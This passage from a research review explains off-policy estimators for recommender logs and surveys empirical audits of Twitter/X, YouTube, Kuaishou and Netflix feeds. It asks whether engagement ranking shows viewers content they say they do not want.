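Self-normalising the estimate helps when the log happens to contain too many clips of one kind. If the old policy had happened to show 220 balanced clips instead of 200, with the same completion rates, the basic estimate would be 0.540 and the self-normalised estimate 0.520, which is closer to the true value of 0.525. The self-normalised estimate is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

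A company can also train a model, r̂, to predict the outcome for any viewer and item, and average its predictions for the new policy. This direct method gives steady answers, but they are wrong wherever the model is wrong. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model and uses the weighted log to correct it:

V_DR = (1/n) Σ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(a,xᵢ) + wᵢ(rᵢ − r̂(aᵢ,xᵢ)) ].

Suppose the model correctly predicts 0.6 for heated clips but predicts 0.5 for balanced ones, where the true rate is 0.45. The direct method then gives 0.55. The log contains ten fewer completed balanced clips than the model predicts, so the correction is −2.5 × 10/1,000, or −0.025, and the corrected estimate is 0.525. The combined method is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the probabilities or the model's predictions are right. In practice, it does not always improve on simpler estimates.

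Jeunen tested these methods on a log from the shopping site ZOZOTOWN. The company had also run the new policy live, so its true value was known. Combining three of the estimators gave an interval less than half as wide as the best single estimator's, a reduction that would otherwise take about four times as much data. The combined estimate was also closer to the true value.

The choice of logging policy can matter even more than the choice of estimator. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new policy that picks evenly from the best ten. A log concentrated on the ten items with the highest estimated appeal gave as accurate an answer from 1,000 records as a log of random picks did from 100,000. They show that when a company knows the new policy and the chance of a good outcome, it should show each item in proportion to

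π(a|x) × √(chance of a good outcome).

To measure gladness under an even split, the feed in the example should have shown balanced clips 59% of the time instead of 20%. About 370 impressions would then have been as informative as 1,000 at the 20% rate. If the company knows neither the new policy nor the outcomes, picking clips at random is the best protection against a very bad estimate. A log collected to serve engagement will usually have too few of the records needed to study regret.

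### Feeds with no randomness

Many large recommenders do not randomise, but sort items by score and show the top of the list. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that random choices from a huge catalogue are inefficient and risky. Without randomisation, overlap fails completely. If the old policy in the example had shown only heated clips, the inverse-propensity estimate of completion under an even split would be 0.30, because balanced clips would contribute nothing to the sum. The self-normalised estimate would be 0.60, as though viewers finished balanced clips as often as heated ones. More data from that policy would not improve either estimate, because it would still include no views of balanced clips.

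Tanaka and colleagues found a partial way round this. Even when the order of a list never varies, users are unpredictable, and sometimes click on the third or fourth item. The method therefore replaces the ratio of showing probabilities with a ratio of click probabilities,

w(x,a) = Pr(click on a | x, π) / Pr(click on a | x, π₀).

If 20% of users clicked on an item when the old ranking put it third, and the new ranking would raise that to 48%, the item gets a weight of 2.4, the ratio of the two rates. The estimate is unbiased if each item had some chance of a click under the old ranking and if what happens after the click doesn't depend on the rest of the list. But the company has to estimate the click probabilities, and errors in their ratio carry over into the result.

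Weighting logged clicks can show what would happen if a list were reordered, but it cannot evaluate posts that never reached the list. For example, if the system filtered out a political explainer before ranking, the logs contain no clicks on it to weight.

### When few viewers answer

The worked example assumed that all 1,000 viewers answered the survey, which put the estimated gain in gladness from an even split at 9 percentage points, give or take 3.4. If a random 5% had answered, the company would have about 50 answers, and the margin would widen to about 15 points. It would still know the effect on completion to within about 3 points, because it records completion every time. The company would then know fairly well how much the new feed would reduce engagement, but it couldn't tell whether viewers would be any happier with it.

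Real surveys are much sparser than that. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of users click on it. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views, so a thousand answers would take at least ten million views. A service of that size can manage this, but a person who watches 200 videos a day would answer, on average, at most once in 50 days.

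An estimator can correct for missing answers by dividing each answer received by the probability of receiving it. This correction multiplies the earlier one, so with a 5% response rate, an answer about a balanced clip has a weight of 2.5 × 20, or 50. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, studied this in simulations where the chance of observing an outcome fell with its position on the screen. Using the exact probabilities removed the bias but made the estimates very noisy. Using a simple average for each position worked better, and with the strongest position effect they tried, it cut the mean squared error by 88% compared with ignoring the missing outcomes.

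Behaviour can also fill in for some of the missing answers. Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, use a method with three parts. They apply it to training policies, but the same parts give an estimate of a policy's value:

V = (1/n) Σ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ,a) + wᵢ(q̂(xᵢ,aᵢ,sᵢ) − q̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)) + (oᵢ/pᵢ) wᵢ(rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ,aᵢ,sᵢ)) ].

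Here rᵢ is the survey answer, oᵢ is 1 if the viewer gave one, pᵢ is the chance that she would, and sᵢ is her behaviour, such as whether she finished watching. The model q̂ predicts the answer, with or without sᵢ as an input. The first part is the model's prediction for the new feed. The second adjusts that prediction using every viewer's behaviour, and the third corrects it using the few survey answers received. With a perfect model, and under the assumptions used above to calculate r(π), adding the behaviour would reduce the noise about as much as doubling the number of answers.

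A study of exploitation needs the third part. A company that used completion as a stand-in for gladness would find that an even split does worse than the old feed, 0.525 against 0.57, even though viewers are happier with the even split. Treating engagement as a proxy for satisfaction assumes that the gap between them does not matter, but the study is supposed to find out whether it does.

Takehi and colleagues tested their method on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 users watched all 3,317 videos, and the method did better than those that used only the sparse outcome or only the dense ones. As the sparse outcome, they used watch time relative to the video's length and hid it in 80% of cases to imitate a survey. This imitation survey had at least 2,000 times the response rate of Kuaishou's real one. The test shows that the method can recover hidden engagement data, but not how well behaviour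 predicts what viewers would say on reflection.

Both methods also assume that whether a viewer answers depends on who she is or where the item appears, not on what she thought of the clip. Kuaishou's questionnaire breaks this assumption because it appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so viewers who swipe away at once never see it. This biases an estimate of r(π), which concerns finished clips, less than an estimate of how glad viewers are overall. Li and colleagues also report that dissatisfied users engaged less than usual with the videos they disliked, which they treat as a sign that the survey is valid. For a study of exploitation, though, the most informative answers come from people who watched to the end and were dissatisfied.

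### Random videos in a real feed

Kuaishou has also created one of the few public logs with randomised recommendations. For seventeen days in April and May 2022, the company occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting data, which cover 27,285 users and about 1.19 million random insertions. The data include twelve kinds of feedback, such as watching, liking and a "hate" signal, but no survey answers. Gao and colleagues withheld the probability of an insertion for commercial reasons, but each video in the pool was equally likely to be chosen for each insertion, so the random part of the log has known propensities.

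*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used these insertions to check the kind of dashboard companies use to compare categories of content. The study kept 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appear in both the random and the normal parts of the log. On average, users watched 33.6% of a video's length when the recommender chose it and 13.3% when it was inserted at random. The order of the 38 categories changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two parts. Seven of the ten most-watched categories in the random part were also in the top ten in the normal part.

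A dashboard built from normal recommendations greatly overstates how much people would watch if videos were chosen at random, but it gives a fair idea of which categories they watch longest. The category ranking is less reliable for clicks, where the rank correlation was only 0.44.

Zhang and colleagues also split the average gap into two parts. About 27% arose because the recommender showed some videos in a category more often than others. The other 73% remained when they compared the same videos. Part of that is presumably because the recommender sends each video to people likely to watch it, but the two logs can also differ in time of day, position and what the user had just seen. The log does not record where a random video appeared or which video it replaced. Since a video's category is fixed, the insertions also can't show what would happen if the same story were told more calmly.

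The audit also doesn't show whether the recommender served its users well, since the extra watching could come from videos people are glad they watched or from ones they can't stop watching. Asking users how satisfied they were after both random and recommended videos would help distinguish the two, and would also supply the random baseline that Meta's survey figures lack.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for each category during the first nine days, then used it to correct the dashboard for the next eight. The average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025, compared with 0.053 when they applied a single correction to every category. A short period of random insertion can therefore improve the dashboard's figures for at least another week. However, the researchers could not show that better figures led to better choices of category. The main audit covers only about half of the eligible users,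 those who saw at least five categories in the normal feed.

In their simulations, noise matters as much as bias. When the old and new policies overlapped only weakly, weighting by the exact probabilities gave an average error of 0.052 and left an effective sample of about 5% of the rows. A crude adjustment for how much each user normally watches was biased but less noisy, and its average error was 0.021. With five times as many impressions per user, the error from weighting fell by about half.

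### What would take a title's place

Netflix uses random exploration and recorded probabilities in its working systems. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that estimates how much engagement the service would lose if it removed an item and the recommender showed its next-best choice instead. This differs from counting an item's views, because a popular title may have a substitute that would do almost as well.

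The calculation compares two policies. One always shows the recommender's top pick. The other does too, except that it shows the second choice when the top pick is the removed item. Because of random exploration, the log includes cases where viewers saw the second choice, and the self-normalised estimator weights them. The item's contribution is the difference between the two policies' estimates.

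When several stages of selection come before the final ranking, Guo and colleagues multiply how much an item adds when it is eligible to appear by how often it is eligible. An item that adds 0.5 and is eligible for 1% of viewers has the same total as one that adds 0.01 and is eligible for half of them. Keeping the two quantities separate distinguishes a niche title that delights a few people from a dull one that reaches many. Besbes and colleagues' model suggests that ranking by engagement tends to leave out those niche titles.

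Guo and colleagues checked the method against 11 experiments in which Netflix had removed rows of titles from its home page and measured the lost engagement. The estimates from the log accounted for most of the variation between experiments (R² = 0.82). This is good evidence that off-policy estimates can work on a large service, although 11 experiments is a small sample, and estimates with a high R² can still be consistently too high or too low.

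The outcome measured in each case was engagement, but the same calculation could use survey answers. It would then be suited to testing whether removing heated clips would help viewers, because that depends on what the recommender would show instead, which might be an explainer or an equally heated clip from a different source.

### Two viewers with the same log

Better weighting cannot overcome a more basic limit. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved that under some conditions no amount of behavioural data can distinguish a biased person from an unbiased one with other tastes. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between options, learns from how each one turns out, and gradually favours those that seem best. An observer sees only the choices. The person has a fixed bias if she recognises a good outcome as good with probability u and mistakes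 a bad outcome for a good one with probability v. An option that is really good with probability μ then seems good with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

For one hypothetical viewer, heated clips are worthwhile 20% of the time and balanced ones 80%. She misjudges them badly, with u = 0.3 and v = 0.7, so heated clips seem worthwhile 62% of the time and balanced ones 38%, and she comes to favour the heated ones. A second viewer judges perfectly, and for him heated clips really are worthwhile 62% of the time and balanced ones 38%. If the two start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, any given sequence of choices is as likely from her as from him. A service therefore cannot use their choices to distinguish them, and if it follows their behaviour, it serves him well and her badly.

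Random insertions do not show whether a viewer chooses a clip because she prefers it or because a bias distorts how she perceives it, since they change only what she is offered. A survey straight after the clip may not show this either. If the biased viewer reports how the clip seemed to her, her answers will match those of a viewer who does prefer it as closely as her choices do. The observer needs evidence the bias does not distort in the same way, such as her judgement of the clip a week later.

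This bias is extreme because it reverses her order of preference. Whenever u is larger than v, the better option still seems better to her, and she will tend to find it. That milder bias is just as invisible but does less harm.

Biechy and colleagues reached a more hopeful result for confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the person already believes. Someone who expects an option to be good discounts its failures and may stay with a poor choice forever. An observer can detect this by making the option fail repeatedly, because a biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have given up. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. A gentler version, which intervened only when people chose the option themselves, took 27 rounds and imposed an average of 9.6 failures on unbiased people.

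The same test can fail to reveal a fixed bias. If v is zero, the person never mistakes a bad outcome for a good one, so forced failures look the same to both types and the observer learns nothing. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would reveal a fixed bias when v is above zero, and whether choices alone can ever reveal confirmation bias.

They do not recommend using the test on real users. They say that services should never fabricate outcomes, and sixteen bad recommendations in a row would drive many people away. They ran no experiments on people, so nobody knows how closely real viewers resemble either type. Despite the theorem, a researcher who could justify stronger assumptions about how people choose might still be able to tell the two viewers apart from a log, but those assumptions would have to come from outside the log.

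### Beyond the next clip

The estimates in the worked example all treat each impression as a separate event. Matveev and colleagues point out that estimators of this kind reflect only the immediate reward. If a heated clip tonight made a viewer easier to engage next month, the estimate would include tonight's completion but not the later engagement. The viewers in the log have also spent months with the old feed, so the result describes how they would respond to a new feed on its first day.

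Estimators for longer sequences multiply the weights of successive recommendations. After ten clips in the worked example, the product could range from 0.009 to about 9,500, and 1,000 such sequences would provide about as much information as 12 unweighted ones. After twenty clips, they would provide almost no usable information. Matveev and colleagues limit the problem in training by multiplying the weights for only a few steps. They evaluate the result with a sequential version of the doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with a model that predicts how users respond.

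These methods may be adequate for a single session of music. Researchers can't use them to study preferences that shift over months unless they trust a learned model of how viewers change. Carroll and colleagues' model of this kind overrated a harmful policy even in simulation.

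## Do real feeds favour content that viewers say they do not want?

Outside researchers rarely get a platform's logs, and they almost never get the choice probabilities needed for off-policy estimates. But they can get a copy of the feed itself if users agree to install a browser extension that records it. Several teams have used these copies to compare what a platform's ranking algorithm showed people with what they had asked for by following accounts, subscribing to channels or answering surveys.

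### Twenty tweets from two feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. All of them used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 people. The researchers used a browser extension to copy the top of each user's engagement-ranked feed, and requested the user's chronological feed at the same time. An overlay hid the page so that users didn't see the tweets early.

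They kept the first ten tweets from each feed, left out advertisements, and showed the user all of them in random order. On average, the two feeds had two or three tweets in common. For each tweet, the user said how angry, anxious, happy or sad its author seemed and how the tweet made her feel. If she considered it political, she also judged its leaning, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed her opinion of either side. Finally, she said whether she wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, and she could also answer "indifferent". Some people took part up to four times, so the study has 1,730 pairs of feeds.

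Milli and colleagues found that tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the other side (0.24) than tweets in the chronological feed. These differences are in standard deviations (SD), based on how much users' averages vary in the chronological feed. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt angrier (0.27) and thought worse of their political opponents (−0.17), but they felt slightly happier (0.12). The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that platforms choose rankings that bring people back.

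Users gave a mixed verdict on whether they wanted these tweets.

| | Chronological | Engagement-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |
| All tweets: wanted | 63% | 65% |
| All tweets: unwanted | 13% | 13% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 60% | 56% |
| Political tweets: unwanted | 16% | 22% |

Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. They rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 SD.

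A company that surveyed its users about the whole feed would have seen only the small improvement. The figures for hostile tweets imply that about a quarter of each feed was political. If so, compared with the chronological feed, ranking by engagement lowered the unwanted share of non-political tweets from about 12% to about 10% but raised the unwanted share of political tweets by almost six points. The audit therefore supports a narrow claim about political content, not the broad claim that ranking by engagement fills feeds with things people don't want. Even among the political tweets that the ranking chose, users wanted more than half.

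### Between an unwanted tweet and exploitation

These percentages describe what each feed offered. The measure of exploitation, r(π), counts only items that the viewer engaged with, and the overlay prevented anyone from engaging with the tweets before the survey. The extra political tweets are evidence of exploitation only if users would have engaged with them despite not wanting them, for instance by stopping to argue. If users would have scrolled past, the ranking mispredicted their behaviour. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, in which the engagement-ranked feed made people spend more time on the service, but those experiments don't show which tweets caused the increase.

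The two feeds also differed for reasons that may have little to do with engagement. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, wrote 151 of the tweets in the chronological feeds and 1,387 (about 8%) of those in the engagement-ranked feeds. The news site Platformer had just alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the allegation was true, users' dislike of those tweets is evidence about Musk's influence, not about learning from engagement. The survey question also named the account, so some users may have been rating the author instead of the tweet. A comparison without Musk's account would be a better test of engagement ranking.

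A chronological feed is not neutral either, because it favours accounts that post constantly. Reuters and the *New York Times* each supplied more than 500 tweets to the chronological feeds, and the ranking removed most of them. The difference in anger may therefore partly reflect the contrast between news headlines and commentators' opinions.

In viewpoint, the ranking made some feeds more balanced. According to the supplement to Milli and colleagues, right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets in left-leaning users' chronological feeds and 16% in their engagement-ranked feeds. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning tweets was 21% in both. More than three-quarters of the participants leaned left, so the extra unwanted tweets may have annoyed them by coming from the other side as much as by being angry. (When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what users said they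 wanted, the tweets that disappeared came largely from the other side.)

The supplement reports another test of whether stronger optimisation makes things worse. If it does, tweets at the very top of the engagement-ranked feed might be angrier or less welcome than those in tenth place. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference, but the top ten tweets were all selected from a very large pool, so their predicted engagement may have varied little.

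### Nineteen values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with the values that people say guide their lives, which are more stable than reactions to single tweets. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and collected each person's For You and Following feeds.

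They used the nineteen values from Schwartz's theory, the same ones that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues put on sliders. The theory arranges these in a circle with four main groups:

- Self-transcendence includes caring, tolerance and the protection of nature.
- Conservation includes tradition, security and following rules.
- Self-enhancement includes achievement and power.
- Openness to change includes independence and excitement.

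Values close together on the circle tend to be compatible, while those on opposite sides tend to conflict.

To compare people's values with those in posts, the researchers needed to know which values each post expresses, and people disagree about that. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people each labelled thirty posts from real X feeds, 5,211 posts in all. Everyone who labelled a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed equality and not tradition, but they were divided on whether it expressed humility. Agreement was low overall, and an off-the-shelf language model agreed with people even less than they agreed with each other.

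The researchers therefore trained a model to predict how a person would label a post, using a few of her own labels for calibration. Its predictions had a 66% higher rank correlation with a person's labels than other people's labels did. The audit of X relies on this method. Random labelling errors would tend to pull the audit's correlations towards zero, so they are unlikely to explain a negative one. A systematic error could explain it, for instance if the model labelled every angry post about crime as expressing concern for security.

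Epstein and colleagues treated the posts from accounts a person followed as the set X could choose from, and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed. X amplified posts expressing conservation most (a coefficient of 0.133), followed by openness to change (0.034). It demoted posts expressing self-transcendence, which includes caring (−0.054), and self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement (−0.036), so the ranking did not simply reward selfishness.

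The researchers then compared these patterns with each person's own order of priorities. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly, and a correlation of −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

| Match with users' own values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.302 | – | – |
| What the ranking amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
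| What it amplified, replication | – | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts the user liked | – | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | – | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | – | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Democrats and Republicans followed accounts that tended to express their values, and these accounts matched each party's values equally closely. The ranking then favoured posts that fitted those values less well. In the replication, it did so again for Democrats but slightly favoured posts that fitted Republicans' values, so only the result for Democrats is secure.

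The negative correlation describes how the ranking changes the mix of posts from accounts a user follows, and the resulting feed may still suit her. Suppose that 30% of those posts express caring, which she values highly, and 10% express tradition, which she doesn't. If the ranking lowers the share of caring posts to 28.5% and raises the share of traditional ones to 11%, her feed still reflects her priorities, but less strongly than the posts from accounts she follows do.

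The party difference could also arise if X ranked posts in the same way for everybody. The paper describes one amplification coefficient for each value, estimated across participants. On that basis, Democrats would get a lower score whenever they care less than Republicans about tradition, security and rules. The difference would then show whose values the ranking suits, rather than that X had learned to treat Democrats differently.

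### Holding a value and wanting to read about it

Unlike Milli and colleagues, Epstein and colleagues did not ask people which posts they wanted, and people's values don't always indicate this. A nurse who values caring most may open X for football scores. Someone who places little value on tradition may want to know what traditionalists are saying, particularly a few weeks before an election. And a reader who values concern for others may dislike the tone of a furious post condemning injustice, even though the post expresses that concern.

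There is some evidence that people want content that fits their values. The participants tended to follow accounts that shared their values, and their likes and reposts fitted those values too. In the slider experiments by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, the feeds that people built also tended to match their values. But a correlation of 0.3 is weak enough that people may also want many posts unrelated to their values, such as posts about football. The value audit shows that X's ranking moves away from one kind of self-description, but Milli and colleagues' survey is better evidence about unwanted posts.

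### What a reply tells the ranking

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the reason a ranking that learns from people's behaviour doesn't favour posts that fit their values, even if those are the posts they like and repost. People often reply to posts to argue with them, and in the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could carry up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. On this account, when a Democrat replies to a post she objects to, the system shows her more like it, and her replies to those lead it to show her still more. Republicans would be less exposed because the posts that get the most engagement on X tend to fit their values better.

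If a user is twenty times as likely to like a typical post as to reply to it, the predicted reply would still add about a third more to the post's score than the predicted like under the 2023 weights. Under the August 2026 weights, it would add half as much as the like. Rare behaviour can therefore influence a feed, to an extent that depends on the weights.

There is little evidence for the loop. Replies were 6.8% of the recorded engagement. The researchers had labelled values for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies, divided between the parties. They recorded engagement for just 24 hours after copying the feeds, so they could not observe whether people's replies changed what they saw later. They say the explanation needs a causal test. Researchers could ask randomly chosen users to stop replying to political posts for a month, and see whether their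 feeds moved closer to their values than other users' feeds did.

Some accounts of the study go beyond its data. Users in the study were less likely to like or repost content they disagreed with, but Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article, describes them as more likely to engage with it.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. Bier added that X had since given the predictor a fifteenfold boost for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but the admission went against the company's interest, and it supports Epstein and colleagues,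 who had singled out the same part of the formula from outside the company.

### Did the viewers go looking for it?

A feed might also be partisan simply because its users are. Researchers first debated this possibility about YouTube, which critics in the late 2010s accused of gradually leading ordinary viewers towards extremism.

One way to check is to have automated accounts follow recommendations blindly. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* scored videos from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right. As the accounts followed the recommendations, the average score went from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing, so recommendations that were already strongly partisan became only slightly more so. But an automated account has no wishes, so it can't show what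 a person with the same history would have watched without the recommendations.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories, most of them heavy in far-right videos, from the browsing records of a large American panel. For each history, four bots logged in and watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three each followed a fixed rule: choose the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the home page.

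The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers. When the bot chose from the sidebar, the difference grew by about 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60, so thirty such videos widened it by about 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the partisanship scores. When a bot with a far-right history switched to a centrist person's viewing, far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the home page after 90.

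This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender, in early 2023, was not pulling viewers towards the extremes by itself. It is much weaker evidence about exploitation, because a bot can't be tempted. Suppose the sidebar offers nine moderate videos and one inflammatory one. A bot that picks at random will watch the inflammatory video 10% of the time, while a viewer who can't resist it will watch it every time. Under this method, the whole difference counts as her preference, although she would not have watched the video if the sidebar hadn't offered it. In Anwar and colleagues' model of tempting menus, this is how a service harms its users. The bot that copied the real person doesn't show what a viewer would watch without recommendations either, since the person had probably found many of those videos through recommendations.

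In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans viewed on YouTube between July and December 2020, what YouTube recommended alongside it, and which page they had come from. A subscription indicated that a viewer had chosen a channel deliberately, and arriving through a link on another site indicated that YouTube had not led the viewer there.

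A small group of people who had expressed high racial or gender resentment in surveys did most of the viewing of extremist channels and of "alternative" channels, which promote discredited views as unfairly marginalised. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or reached them through outside links. Of the participants who did not subscribe to any such channel, only 3% watched one of their videos after YouTube recommended it. Chen and colleagues call this figure a lower bound, and add that the people most easily drawn in may already have subscribed before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce borderline content.

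On Twitter, too, users' own choices accounted for much of the partisanship. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Milli and colleagues' data with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning participants. People who saw the same accounts were more likely to share a political leaning in the chronological feed than in the engagement-ranked one, which suggests that users' choices about whom to follow divide them by party more than the ranking does. The ranking made right-leaning accounts more visible, but this gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or shared them, and whether Twitter had verified the account. The ranking may have favoured agitating posts, and right-leaning accounts may have benefited because they posted more of them. The study is descriptive,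 however, so it cannot establish what caused the gains.

Later work has tried to measure demand directly. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes automated accounts whose feeds leaned Republican. The researchers modelled how far the feeds would have leaned if recommendations had depended only on each video's views, likes, comments and shares, or on its channel's popularity. If a feed leans further than the model predicts, popularity alone does not explain the lean. The comparison is imperfect because a video's popularity depends partly on how often TikTok has already recommended it.

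A feed can respond to demand and exploit its viewers at the same time. An engagement model counts every reply to an infuriating post as demand, so a ranking based on those replies reflects what users do. The YouTube studies are evidence against the idea that recommendations draw unwilling people to extremist channels, at least since 2019. They don't show whether people who watch heated material would choose less of it on reflection, because nobody asked them.

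### How deliberate is a follow?

All these comparisons need a record of what a person chose deliberately. The Twitter and X audits use the accounts they follow, Chen and colleagues use their subscriptions, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues use their viewing history. Past recommendations have influenced all of these records. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so over time the ranking also shapes the chronological feed.

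Suppose 30 of every 100 tweets in a user's engagement-ranked feed are heated, compared with 20 in her chronological feed. An audit comparing the two feeds would estimate the ranking's effect at ten tweets. But if eight of those 20 come from accounts she discovered through the ranking and would not otherwise have followed, its full effect is closer to 18. For viewpoint, the comparison may instead overstate the effect. Efstratiou and colleagues cite an audit of Twitter's follow suggestions, in which automated accounts that ignored the suggestions built more uniform networks than those that accepted them. Auditors could repeat the comparison using only accounts that people had sought out themselves, which they could identify by asking users how they found each account or by checking the company's record of where they pressed "follow".

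The samples also have limits. In Milli and colleagues' study, people agreed to take part 2,504 times, but only 1,730 attempts produced usable answers. Some people declined to install the extension, while others ran into errors or failed attention checks. The participants were younger than Twitter's American users overall (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more Democratic. Quotas like those in the value audit correct for party, but not for willingness to let researchers copy one's feed. The browser extensions and the viewing panel also covered only desktop computers, so they missed phone use in bed at midnight, when people in Ahmed and colleagues' study regretted their sessions more. Someone who is less deliberate at those times would look more deliberate in these data than she is.

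Platforms have often changed by the time an audit of them appears. Milli and colleagues collected their tweets a month before Twitter published its ranking code and two years before their paper came out. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that nobody outside YouTube can rebuild the system that ran before 2019, so the early accusations may have been true at the time. X's recent change to the reply predictor makes it possible to test whether replies were the reason that the For You feed went against its users' values. If they were, a repeat of Epstein and colleagues' audit should now find a correlation much closer to zero than −0.150, provided that users' follows and values have stayed roughly the same.

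## Do viewers who reflect want balanced content?

Researchers know more about what people reject than about what people would choose instead. A user who says she doesn't want an angry political tweet might prefer a calm one on the same subject, a football score, or an equally angry tweet from her own side, which would make her feed more one-sided.

### A feed built from ratings

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings from their Twitter audit to build a third feed for each user, the stated-preference timeline. They drew it from the twenty or so tweets the user had rated, which came from the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want them. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. Unlike the main audit, this analysis was exploratory, meaning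 the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

The table shows how far each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. The second column is a rough estimate for ten tweets picked at random from the same pool, which would fall about halfway between the two original feeds. The last column shows a variant that penalises hostile tweets.

| | Engagement-ranked | Random pick | Best-rated | Best-rated, hostility penalised |
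|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reader's view of opponents | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The best-rated tweets were much less angry and partisan than the engagement-ranked ones. But picking tweets at random from the same pool would have produced about two-thirds of the drop in anger, because half the pool came from the calmer chronological feed. Users' ratings account for the rest. The ratings did much more to select tweets that made readers happy than to select less angry ones, but readers reported their feelings and their ratings in the same survey, so one answer may have influenced the other.

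Americans also say that angry content should not spread. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje, Robertson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 511 people chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents expected divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation to go viral, but thought none of these should. They wanted accurate, nuanced and educational posts to spread instead, and their answers depended only weakly on their politics. In a later review, *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) argue that widely shared content is often not widely liked. However, people can think platforms shouldn't spread outrage and still enjoy some of it themselves.

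There is fairly good evidence, from both kinds of question, that people would choose a calmer feed than the engagement-ranked one. This doesn't show that they want a calm feed, because the best-rated tweets were still slightly angrier than those in the chronological feed.

### Hostility towards whom?

The stated-preference timeline was less hostile than the engagement-ranked feed almost entirely because it removed attacks on the reader's own side, and less partisan mostly because it removed tweets by the other side. The share of political tweets that attacked the reader's political opponents barely changed, from 34% in the engagement-ranked feed to 33% in the stated-preference timeline. Of the three feeds, the stated-preference timeline had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest from the other. It also left readers' opinion of their opponents about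 where a random pick would have.

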